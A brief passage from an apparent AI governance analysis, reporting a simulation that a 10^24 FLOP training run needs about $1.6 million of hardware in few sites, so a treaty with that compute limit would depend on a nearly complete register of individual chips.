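In the simulation, the hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only $1.6 million and fits in very few sites, so there would be fewer purchases to trace and fewer people who might reveal it. The memory limit doesn't help at this scale either, so a treaty with a compute limit this low would depend heavily on a nearly complete register of individual chips.
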